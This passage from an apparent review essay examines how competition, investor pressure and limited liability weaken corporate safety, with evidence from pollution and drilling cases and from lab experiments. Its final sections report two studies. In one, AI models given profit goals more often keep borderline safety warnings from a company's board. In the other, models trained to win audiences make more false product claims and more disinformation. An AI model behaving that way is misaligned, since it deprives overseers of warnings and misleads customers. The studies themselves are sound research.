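A minimum standard for the clients' finished products has no effect if it is below the level they would choose anyway. A higher standard makes the clients invest more and never makes the provider invest less. A minimum standard for the provider's own model may only shift work from the clients to the provider, unless it exceeds the clients' target. Strict standards reduce profits, and if they are strict enough, clients may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. These results assume perfect enforcement. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues found that weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy attributes that finding to the earlier model's different treatment of costs and its lack of competition between clients.

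The main version of the model has only one provider, so it cannot show what happens when several developers race. It also assumes that clients bear all accident costs and leaves out catastrophic risks, so its results are compatible with the race model. A travel agency, for example, will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay for one that is harder to use in an attack on a hospital, because others would bear that harm.

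### Research that rivals can copy

Trout divides safety work in a similar way. Businesses are reluctant to use AI models for important work because the models sometimes "hallucinate", or present false statements as fact. A developer that solved this problem would win customers, while preventing a rare catastrophe gives a developer no such clear advantage. The prize for being first makes companies spend more on research overall, but they direct the money towards whatever secures the lead.

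Safety research is also at a disadvantage because most of its cost comes before any sales. A research programme might cost $30 million and prevent accidents that would have cost a company $1 per customer. A single company with 100 million customers would save $100 million, so it would pay for the research. If five companies had 20 million customers each, each would save only $20 million, so none would pay for it alone.

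A company that would profit from safety research may still wait for someone else to fund it if rivals can copy the results. Economists call the benefit to rivals a spillover. Once the research exists, copying improves safety because one company's discovery protects every company's customers, but the expectation of copying can leave some research undone. Trout expects developers to fund routine improvements to their training methods and neglect exploratory work, such as finding new ways to build systems that are safe by design.

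The evidence for this shortage is limited. Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures opinion and does not show that competition caused the neglect. One study of pollution found that companies in more concentrated industries did more to control it, but later work contradicted this finding.

Rivals could share the cost of research instead. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety-testing pilot in 2025. But Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may deter such cooperation.

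### A reputation that rivals share

One company's accident can also damage its competitors. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. If an AI disaster cost each of six developers $100 billion in lost business, the developer at fault would bear only a sixth of the industry's loss, so it would have too little reason to prevent the disaster, even counting only harm to the industry. Trout adds that a careless company benefits from the reputation its more careful rivals have earned, because customers often know an industry's reputation better than the safety of a particular product.

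The same shared loss gives companies a reason to police each other. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on their performance. An insurer owned by the operators covers only institute members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this unusually effective industry self-regulation, but stresses that a federal regulator that can revoke licences backs it. Askell and colleagues note that a similar programme in the chemical industry, which unlike the institute had no agreement with a regulator, is generally considered less successful.

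A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did so out of court. Protecting the industry's reputation this way probably made it harder for outsiders to learn how safe the plants were. The nuclear industry also organised itself only after a serious accident, and organising afterwards would be too late for the worst AI disasters.

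### What the demand for market share adds

Falling behind hurts a company more when its investors want it to win market share. In 2025 Trout described AI start-ups that were losing large sums and needed investors' money to survive. If such a company failed to grow as promised, it could lose its funding and have to close or sell itself to more aggressive owners. Its managers would probably worry more about that than about a lawsuit over a rare accident.

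Trout draws here on a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, in which a company that fails loses its future profits as well as its present assets. If an accident is the main threat to its survival, it may take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would cause it to take.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is deciding whether to delay a release for a month of testing. The delay would add 2 percentage points to the chance that it fails to raise money and collapses, an expected cost of $2 billion. The testing would remove a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident that would destroy the company, a benefit worth $100 million to it, so it releases the model without testing. If its funding were secure, it would weigh that $100 million against only the ordinary cost of a month's delay. A slow month is less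 likely to ruin OpenAI or Anthropic today, although their compute commitments still make them depend on growth.

Investors may also see the race differently from founders. A shareholder whose whole stake is in one developer could lose all of it if a rival took the entire market, and could lose no more than that in a disaster that bankrupted the company. In purely financial terms, the two outcomes are about equally bad for him, so his e is close to 1. A founder who fears for his life has a much lower e, and so does an investor who owns equal stakes in all the competing developers. The pressure to race should therefore be strongest from investors who have bet on a single company, and weaker if they expect several developers to prosper.

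Pressure for growth gives a developer more reason to fix the frequent, visible safety faults that drive paying customers to a rival. But competition weakens safety most where it protects against rare catastrophes and harm to third parties, because customers seldom pay for that protection and it may delay a release.

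## Natural experiments in other industries

Economic theory predicts that a company takes less care when other people bear the cost of an accident, but not how much less. Researchers can estimate the effect when a court ruling or a new law changes who pays for accidents at some companies but not at similar ones. If the two groups behaved alike before the change and differently afterwards, the change is the likely cause. The clearest cases come from industrial waste and oil drilling, where most of the victims are neighbours and taxpayers rather than customers.

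### A ruling that protected parent companies

American law makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land, even after a site has closed. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a polluter to do the work, or do it itself and bill the polluter. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) reports that a clean-up at one of the agency's priority sites costs $43 million on average. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Assarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three filed for bankruptcy and it recovered only a fraction of each claim.

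Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the EPA may try to make its parent company pay instead. Before 1998, the EPA's chances of succeeding depended on where the plant was. In seven of the eleven regional circuits, courts could hold a parent liable for controlling its subsidiary or, in three of those seven, just for having the power to control it. Courts in the other four generally required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A parent could still be liable if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting facility itself, but no longer for ordinary supervision of a subsidiary.

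Akey and Appel compared plants in the seven circuits where parent companies gained protection with plants in the four where little changed. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. They made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals, so a downturn at one company or a new use for one solvent should not distort the result. In the five years after the ruling, the protected parents' plants released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants.

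These plants made 15 to 17 per cent fewer of the changes to equipment and processes that reduce waste. They did not produce more or employ more people, and better record-keeping and similar housekeeping measures continued as before. The ruling therefore seems to have reduced spending on prevention, as Shavell's theory predicts. Shareholders also gained from the ruling, with shares in the most exposed parent companies rising by about 1 per cent around the court's hearing.

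The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already close to being unable to pay, where the parent's protection mattered most. It was also concentrated among parents near financial distress or already owing money for clean-ups, and among companies whose executives' pay rose when the share price became more volatile. Such pay works like the call option that Jensen and Meckling described. The response was especially strong at plants with publicly traded parents. Akey and Appel suggest this may be because listed companies use more share-based pay.

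These estimates are reliable only if nothing else changed in the seven circuits at the same time. In Akey and Appel's 2018 draft, plants without a parent company showed no such increase, which is some evidence against another cause. The main effect was 10 per cent in the draft and 5 to 9 per cent in the version published in 2021, so its size depends somewhat on the method. Companies also report their own emissions, although an EPA audit found that plants' figures were within 3 per cent of its surveyors' estimates in most industries. Comparing plants of the same parent could also exaggerate the total increase if the parent moved dirty work from one region to another, but this is less likely because production did not change.

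A later ruling, the 2008 *Apex Oil* decision, had the opposite effect. It made it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), bond prices fell and loans became more expensive for companies near bankruptcy that released the chemicals covered by these duties, and those companies then polluted less. The people who finance a company can therefore press for caution as well as risk, if the harm would cost them money. The effect appeared only at companies near bankruptcy, because lenders to a healthy company expect to be repaid anyway.

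### Moving dangerous work into small firms

A large company can also limit its liability by having someone else do the dangerous work. In 1973, Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone itself and hired Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the finished pesticide back to it. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and the plant's emissions occasionally stopped nearby traffic. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) gives this as a well-known example of risky work moving to a company that cannot pay. Allied was not fully protected, however, because investigators found that it too had illegally discharged Kepone into the James River.

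Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy, studying hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which cause disease many years after exposure. The delay gives a company time to reorganise before anyone sues. They argue that changes to liability rules in the early 1970s gave large companies a reason to hand over their most dangerous tasks to small ones, and they link those changes to the number of small companies entering hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that where employees' exposure to hazardous materials created a legal threat, companies were less likely to carry out every stage of production themselves, and small firms produced more of the industry's output.

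This evidence is weaker than the evidence from *Bestfoods*. The two studies share an author, and small firms may have entered hazardous industries for other reasons, such as new technology or cheaper labour. Counting new firms also does not show whether anyone founded them to avoid paying damages.

Alberini and Austin tested whether strict liability reduces toxic spills, using the spread of state clean-up laws between 1987 and 1995, when the number of states with strict liability rose from 27 to 40. States with strict liability recorded more spills, but states with serious spills were also more likely to adopt it. After accounting for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe. Their result is less secure than a comparison in which a court imposed the change, because it depends on their having modelled the states' decisions correctly.

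Their 1999 paper also found signs that companies were passing risky production to smaller firms, and called the tendency widespread. The abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* is more cautious. It concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had "not necessarily grown" as a result. Companies do therefore move risk into small firms, but it is uncertain how widely they do so.

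Companies can also separate themselves from old liabilities by moving a polluting business and its liabilities into a new company with its own shares. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) explains that closing the business would not end the owner's duty to clean up. If the new company later fails, its creditors and the public may have to cover what it cannot pay.

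### Making small drillers carry insurance

An oil well can leak for years after it stops producing unless someone plugs it. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan", and the state must either pay to plug it or leave it open. Many Texas operators were small enough that they could easily fail. Of the state's roughly 8,200 oil and gas producers between 1996 and 2002, four-fifths had revenue below about $1.05 million a year.

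In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to post a bond, which the state could draw on if the operator did not meet its obligations. The rule took effect for each company when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when the rule would first apply to them. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this timing to measure the rule's effects. The insurers that sold the bonds priced them partly on the operator's safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019), so careless companies had to pay more or leave the industry.

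Many small companies left. Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the share of producers leaving that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10 per cent. The paper's online appendix gives these exit rates, for years that run from March to February:

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
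| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the departing companies' oil production. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 15.6 per cent of leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9 per cent in the surrounding years.

The environmental improvements were much larger than the change in *Bestfoods*. Companies that left the industry orphaned 65 per cent fewer wells per lease than before, and 76 per cent fewer among the smallest four-fifths of producers. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25 per cent per lease, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 per cent per active drilling rig. Violations by large producers barely changed. The rule gave these companies little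 new reason to be careful because they already had enough assets to pay for ordinary damage.

The estimate for blowouts is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he compared the state's monthly totals before and after the law. A general improvement in drilling would also have lowered those totals. When he compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, the fall attributable to the Texas law shrank to 51 per cent, which is still large. Texas changed several other drilling rules in 2001 and 2002, but most concerned paperwork.

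The rule reduced harm partly by removing careless operators and partly by making the rest more careful. It may also have removed some companies that did more good than harm, because a small operator without an insurer might have to deposit the whole bond in cash. The size of the bond also matters. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that 11 of the 13 American states it examined required bonds too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

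### Listed companies, earnings targets and private equity

These rulings and laws changed who would pay for harm. To learn whether investors make companies less careful, researchers have to compare companies with different owners or under different financial pressure. Owners choose which companies to buy, and companies choose whether to list their shares, so these comparisons are harder to interpret.

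Shive and Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, compared the greenhouse gas emissions of American companies. After allowing for differences in industry, location and size, they found that independent private companies emitted less than listed companies and were less likely to incur EPA penalties. But private companies backed by investment firms were no cleaner than listed ones, which suggests that having outside investors who want a financial return may matter more than being listed. Among listed companies, though, those in which mutual funds held more shares emitted less. Mutual funds usually own shares in many companies, so this fits the theory that a diversified investor may prefer caution, although the funds may instead be buying companies that were already cleaner.

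A listed company's share price may drop if its earnings fall slightly short of financial analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found higher rates of workplace injury at companies that just met or narrowly beat these forecasts than at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The first group also gave employees heavier workloads and made unusual cuts to spending that managers can easily postpone. The link with injuries was stronger where injury claims had less effect on a company's insurance premiums, which suggests that managers cut safety more readily when accidents cost the company less.

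The pattern around the forecasts makes earnings pressure a plausible cause, but it is weaker evidence than a change imposed from outside, because no lottery or court ruling determined which companies narrowly met their forecasts. A surge in orders, for example, could raise earnings just enough to meet a forecast and also exhaust the workforce, even if no one decided to neglect safety. Employees are also not outsiders to the company in the way that people living near a landfill are, since they can bargain over conditions, strike or leave.

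Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that going to an American nursing home owned by private equity raised short-stay patients' risk of death, and that such homes cut back on nursing staff. Sicker patients might choose different homes from healthier ones, so the researchers relied on people's tendency to choose a home nearby. Whether a private equity firm owns the closest suitable home depends partly on luck, much like a random assignment.

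The study's method accounts for differences between patients, but private equity firms may still choose homes that differ in ways the data do not capture. Nursing homes are also an unusual market, because frail patients cannot easily judge the quality of care and the government often pays the bill. The study therefore shows that owners seeking a quick return can harm even their own customers when those customers cannot easily judge quality.

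Managers sometimes respond to financial danger by reducing risk. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied companies that faced new liability because their workers had been exposed to substances later identified as carcinogens. Many responded by buying large, unrelated businesses with steady income, which made the company less likely to fail but did nothing to help the exposed workers. Shareholders disliked these purchases, and a company's share price tended to fall when it announced one. The managers seem to have been protecting their own jobs and wealth. In this case managers wanted less risk than their investors did, so stronger investor control would have pushed the company towards more risk.

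### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

A company that harms people may lose more than it pays in fines and damages, because customers may leave and suppliers may demand better terms. Researchers estimate this extra loss, called the reputational penalty, by measuring how far the company's market value falls when news of the harm breaks, then subtracting its legal and clean-up costs. If a company's value fell by $100 million and it owed $40 million in fines and damages, the reputational penalty would be $60 million.

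Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) applied this method to companies accused of breaking environmental law, in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The fall in the companies' share value was about as large as their legal costs, so investors seem to have expected few customers to leave. If so, most of the penalty came from the law, and a company that escaped legal action would have avoided it. Brady, Evans and Wehrly published a replication study in 2019, and Daniel Klerman published a comment on that study in 2020.

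Harm to customers appears to cost companies more. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Jarrell and Peltzman found that makers of recalled drugs and cars lost far more market value than the recalls cost. The result for cars is doubtful, because Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little evidence of such large losses. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mitchell and Maloney found that airlines' shares fell after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. They found that higher insurance premiums explained only part of the fall, and attributed the rest to lost reputation.

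These studies suggest that markets punish harm to customers more than harm to strangers. In his analysis of insurance, Trout similarly argues that the market adds to the discipline of the law mainly when a product injures its own buyer. But the studies cover different industries in different decades, and the harms differ in more than who suffers them. Plane crashes are sudden and widely publicized, while pollution is often slow and hard to trace, and some environmental violations are breaches of reporting rules that hurt nobody. A clean test would compare harm to strangers with harm to customers that is equally sudden and visible. Three Mile Island was a sudden and visible danger to strangers, and the nuclear industry suffered for it even though customers had no complaint about their electricity.

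### When a company can pay and pollutes anyway

For decades, DuPont made Teflon at a West Virginia plant using C8, a persistent chemical that reached local drinking water. The company was well regarded and able to pay for the damage it caused, so it was not judgment-proof in the ordinary sense. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) examined internal documents that emerged in later lawsuits. The documents indicated that managers had known of the danger and their possible legal liability. Shapira and Zingales concluded that continuing to pollute was probably the profitable choice at the time because DuPont had a reasonable chance of never being caught, even though it eventually paid heavily.

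Suppose, for example, that equipment to stop the pollution costs $20 million today, and that without it the company has a 25 per cent chance of having to pay $300 million in 20 years (these figures are invented). If the company can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, $300 million in 20 years is worth about $45 million today, and a quarter of that is about $11 million. The company therefore saves about $9 million on average by polluting. Delay and uncertain detection reduce the expected penalty in the same way for real companies, however much money they have.

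DuPont also controlled most of the information that neighbours and regulators would have needed to act sooner. Raising the penalty has little effect if the evidence stays in the company's files for 20 years. The study's main weakness is that it covers only one company, chosen because a scandal had already made its files public. It shows that penalties can fail to deter a company that could afford to pay them, but not how often this happens. Shapira and Zingales also had to estimate how likely managers decades earlier would have thought detection was, and a higher estimate would make the decision look like a mistake rather than a calculated choice.

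### From waste and oil to AI

For ordinary AI harms, a frontier developer resembles a large Texas oil company more than a small one. It can pay for the damage from a defamatory answer or a leaked database, so requiring insurance for such harms would probably change its conduct little. Its smaller clients are more like the small drillers. If the law makes whichever company deploys a model liable, the riskiest uses may move to start-ups that would go bankrupt after the first serious accident, as Kepone production moved to Life Sciences. Even the largest developers, like the small drillers, would be unable to pay for a catastrophe that costs trillions.

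Companies near financial distress, and those that paid executives for taking risks, reacted most to the weaker liability after *Bestfoods*, so outsiders could treat both traits as warning signs. An AI developer that could not meet its compute commitments would fit the first description. Shive and Forster's results suggest that a public listing may change a developer less than critics expect, because a venture-backed company already has investors who want a return.

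AI catastrophes cannot be studied in the same way because nobody has records of them comparable to Boomhower's ten years of monthly blowout records or the driller histories available to Texas insurers. Suppose that a new law raised a developer's annual risk of causing a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 1.09 per cent, a 9 per cent increase, which is the top of the range found after *Bestfoods*. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that change would take about 200,000 company-years of data under the old law and as many under the new one.

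Researchers could still measure precautions. Akey and Appel found a larger change in waste-reduction work than in the waste itself, and could compare the two because the law required plants to report both. Equivalent measures for AI would be the weeks a developer spends testing before a release, the staff it assigns to security and the problems it fixes before launch. If developers had to publish these figures in a standard form, researchers could compare them before and after a stock market listing, a funding shortage or a change in liability law, without waiting for a disaster. They could then tell whether developers were taking fewer precautions, but not how much danger each lost week of testing had added.

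## Controlled experiments on profit goals and harm to others

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly choose which participants get an opportunity to profit, so any later difference between the groups comes from that opportunity or from luck.

### Trading at a third party's expense

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered people money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were left over from research and would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and looked after every mouse that a participant saved. According to Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, 787 people took part in Bonn in 2012. Some decided alone whether to take €10 and let the mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide €20, which they received only if they reached a deal, in which case the mouse died. A third group traded in a larger market.

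According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone would let a mouse die for €10 or less. Among sellers, the figure was 72 per cent when people traded in pairs and 76 per cent in a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers. Falk and Szech concluded that trading makes people more willing to harm a third party. Whether people decided alone or traded made little difference to consumer choices with no moral side.

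Breyer and Weimann rejected this conclusion. A shopper normally faces a fixed price and decides alone, so they considered the solitary choice the more typical market. They also counted dead mice instead of willing sellers, and found that almost the same share died in the solitary decisions (45.9 per cent) as in the pairs (47.7 per cent). Falk and Szech replied that if both members of a pair had to be willing, only about 21 per cent of pairs (45.9 per cent of 45.9 per cent) should have made a deal. Breyer and Weimann answered that a deal requires only that the two prices add up to €20 or less, so someone who wants €14 can still trade with someone content with €6.

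They also pointed out that the pairs played ten rounds, while people deciding alone chose once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested whether this explained the gap. They gave students in Zurich a choice between taking up to 20 Swiss francs and having the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Altogether 666 people took part, some as passive recipients. In a separate group of 62, all but one expected most people to consider taking the money socially unacceptable. The table gives the share of participants willing to take 10 francs or less at the patient's expense:

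| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one round of deciding alone with ten rounds of bargaining reproduces Falk and Szech's gap. When the number of rounds is the same, the difference between the settings is small and could easily be chance, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect. With ten rounds, the data are consistent with bargaining doing anything from lowering the share by about 7 percentage points to raising it by about 17. Bartling and colleagues say only that neither experiment shows that markets erode moral values, and that other markets might.

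Repetition matters partly because both teams classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so ten rounds gave each participant ten chances to lapse. Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 never changed their price. Of those 41, 41.5 per cent would take 10 francs or less, as in the one-round experiment. Among the 57 who did change their price, 42.1 per cent would take 10 francs or less in their most generous round, compared with 89.5 per cent in their least generous round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good decision as permission for a worse one. AI developers also choose between speed and caution repeatedly, and a single careless release could cause a catastrophe.

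In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Weber and Yao let buyers choose a less harmful product, an option missing from the experiments above. Sellers in their laboratory market could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more to make a harmless one. Many Swiss sellers and buyers chose the harmless product, and buyers paid extra for it, even when more sellers competed. Harmful products were more common when the researchers ran the market in China. In both countries, people showed less concern for the third party as buyers than when they made a similar choice outside a market. Some customers will therefore pay to protect strangers, but a buyer of AI services seldom knows which developer's model puts strangers at greater risk.

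*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) combined 45 experiments that different research teams had designed to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, but the effect varied considerably between designs.

### Care when liability is limited

In *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules*, Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter (2016) tested how a limit on liability affects care. Participants acted as a firm that could spend money to make a technological disaster less likely. When participants knew the probability of an accident, those with limited liability still spent heavily on prevention on average, as the researchers' theory predicted. They spent less when the probability was ambiguous. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, so developers deciding how much to spend on preventing one face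 the ambiguous case.

Liability may also influence people who expect to escape payment. In *Laws and Norms*, participants could profit from actions that might impose losses on strangers. The researchers compared no law with two liability rules, strict liability and negligence, each enforced either fully or too weakly to deter a purely selfish person. Liability rules made participants more considerate, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. An earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter (1990) favoured a well-set negligence rule, but no real person bore the losses. If people also learn from the law what others expect of them, a judgment-proof company might take somewhat more care than a calculation of its losses implies. Laboratory stakes are too small to show whether this would hold for a decision worth billions of dollars.

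### Telling AI models to pursue profit

Participants in these experiments keep the money, whereas employees often pursue profit because their employer asks them to. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) studied AI models given a similar instruction. Each model was told that it was a financial operations assistant at a fictional cleaning products manufacturer with annual revenue of $85 million. The model had to read a company document, rate any danger and say whether the board should hear about it.

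The experiment used three documents, each containing a possible warning and a reassuring explanation from an in-house expert:

- Workplace injuries rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the total was still below the level that required a report to the board.
- Near-accidents were several times more frequent on the night shift, which the safety manager attributed to better reporting.
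- A cleaner's eye-irritation score fell on the boundary for a stronger warning label, and the regulatory manager favoured the weaker classification.

Every combination of model, document and instruction was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. In a third of the trials, the model received no business goal. In another third, it was told that its primary objective was to maximise the company's profitability, and that its job was to avoid both escalating routine matters and missing serious risks. The remaining trials used a "balanced" version that also described the costs of both mistakes. The eight models were OpenAI's o4-mini, xAI's Grok 3 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and ByteDance's Seed 1.6.

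The profit goal made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. It lowered the share of answers that recommended telling the board from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent, a relative drop of nearly a fifth. The balanced version had smaller effects, of 5.4 and 8.4 points. Models also rated the same danger as less severe when they had a profit goal.

The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99 per cent of their written reasoning, with or without the profit goal, but the goal changed how they used financial arguments. Without it, they argued in 56.0 per cent of the reasoning texts that raising the alarm was better for profits, for example because an investigation would cost less than a lawsuit. With it, that share fell to 46.1 per cent, and the share in which they used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2 to 36.1 per cent. Written reasoning does not always show how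 a model reached its answer, but the main results are based on the models' final reports.

The effect varied widely between models. The profit goal raised risk-dismissing answers by 20.7 points in o4-mini, by more than 15 in Grok 3 Mini and by about 12 in DeepSeek-R1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 barely changed. A profit goal therefore does not always distort a model's judgment. Safety training may protect some models, according to So. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model used more reasoning effort. All eight models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

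### How far the result goes

The instruction in the main experiment combined a profit goal with a warning against raising too many alarms, and the warning alone might have caused the change. A second experiment, with four models and 3,240 trials, therefore omitted the warning and varied only the wording of the goal. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the goal had no effect.

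| Goal given to the model | Change in risk-dismissing answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 points | 0.003 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 points | 0.003 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 points | 0.011 |
| Use sound business judgment | +7.2 points | 0.027 |
| Serve all stakeholders | +6.4 points | 0.051 |
| Pursue profit and safety | +6.4 points | 0.051 |
| Use reasonable diligence | +6.1 points | 0.062 |
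| Safety only | +0.6 points | 0.93 |

An equally forceful safety goal produced no shift. According to So, a model that was only following instructions would have become more cautious under that goal, so he attributes the profit effect to a failure of alignment rather than to obedience. A simpler explanation is that a model that already puts safety first when it has no other goal would not change when told to prioritize safety, while a profit instruction would give it something to weigh against safety. Under either explanation, the company would receive fewer warnings from a model with a profit goal.

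The table also shows that vague appeals to diligence or stakeholders had effects similar in size to those of the profit goal, which weakens the case that profit itself causes the shift. Adding safety to the profit goal did not clearly remove the shift, so companies may not be able to rely on a mixed statement of purpose to keep their AI tools careful.

The effect appeared only in borderline cases. When a document described an obvious emergency, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model raised the alarm whatever its goal. Because So chose documents on which a competent reviewer could reasonably decide either way, a dismissal was not necessarily a mistake. He shows that the goal changed the models' judgments, but not that it made them less accurate.

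The trials also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would, because they repeat three documents and eight models many times. When So allowed for similarities among each model's answers, one analysis gave a p-value of 0.031 and another 0.060, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A further 1,800 trials with documents from five other industries found an average shift of 12.0 points. The shift was positive in all five industries, but statistically significant on its own only in telecoms and merger advice.

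Three AI models scored the answers, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the models tested. Two people checked 100 answers and agreed with the AI judges about as often as with each other, so biased scoring is unlikely to explain the result. So also acknowledges that a single document is much simpler than real work, where a model would see many documents and exchange messages with staff.

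### Training AI models to win an audience

A company can also build a commercial goal into a model by training it on whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each wrote competing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another AI model simulated 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models in the prompts to stay truthful.

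They tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each task. The table shows how often another AI model detected harmful content before training and after the second version of it:

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Election disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
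| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. One trained model claimed that a watch case was silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The paper's abstract reports a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, which is an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell, so success with an audience does not always require more falsehood.

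The link between winning and harm is also weaker than the paper's title implies. Training barely improved Qwen's sales results, yet Qwen misrepresented products more often afterward. Part of that increase may therefore come from the extra training itself, regardless of what it rewarded. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate this effect from the effect of rewarding sales.

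The simulated customers did predict real people's preferences. When people compared pitches from Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). Customers can reward a more persuasive pitch without noticing that it is less accurate. Tsoy's argument that customers will pay for safer AI therefore holds only for faults they can detect.

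### When AI screens a company's safety reports

So's experiment isolates the effect of a goal by changing only the goal, but it does not show what a board would decide. Directors have lawyers, answer to regulators, have reputations to lose, and can ask for a second opinion. They may also own shares and worry about rivals and lenders, so their decisions could be more or less cautious than the models'. The experiment also did not test human managers, who might dismiss as many warnings if given the same documents and instruction.

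But the safeguards around a board work only on problems that reach it. Suppose a company uses a model to screen 1,000 borderline safety reports a year. At the rates in So's main experiment, 744 would go to the board without a profit goal and 605 with one. The profit goal would keep 139 reports from directors who might have taken them seriously, without anyone having decided to hide them. Obvious emergencies would still get through, but the early signs of a rare accident are often ambiguous. If many companies used the same model, they could all miss the same kind of warning.

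A company can check for this cheaply by giving the model the same reports with and without the business goal in its instructions, then having people read the reports where its answers differ. By So's estimate, repeating his main experiment would cost about $123. Deleting the goal should help if the instructions cause the problem, but it would not help if the model had learned the habit in training, as in El and Zou's experiment.

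## Measured costs that fall on people outside the companies

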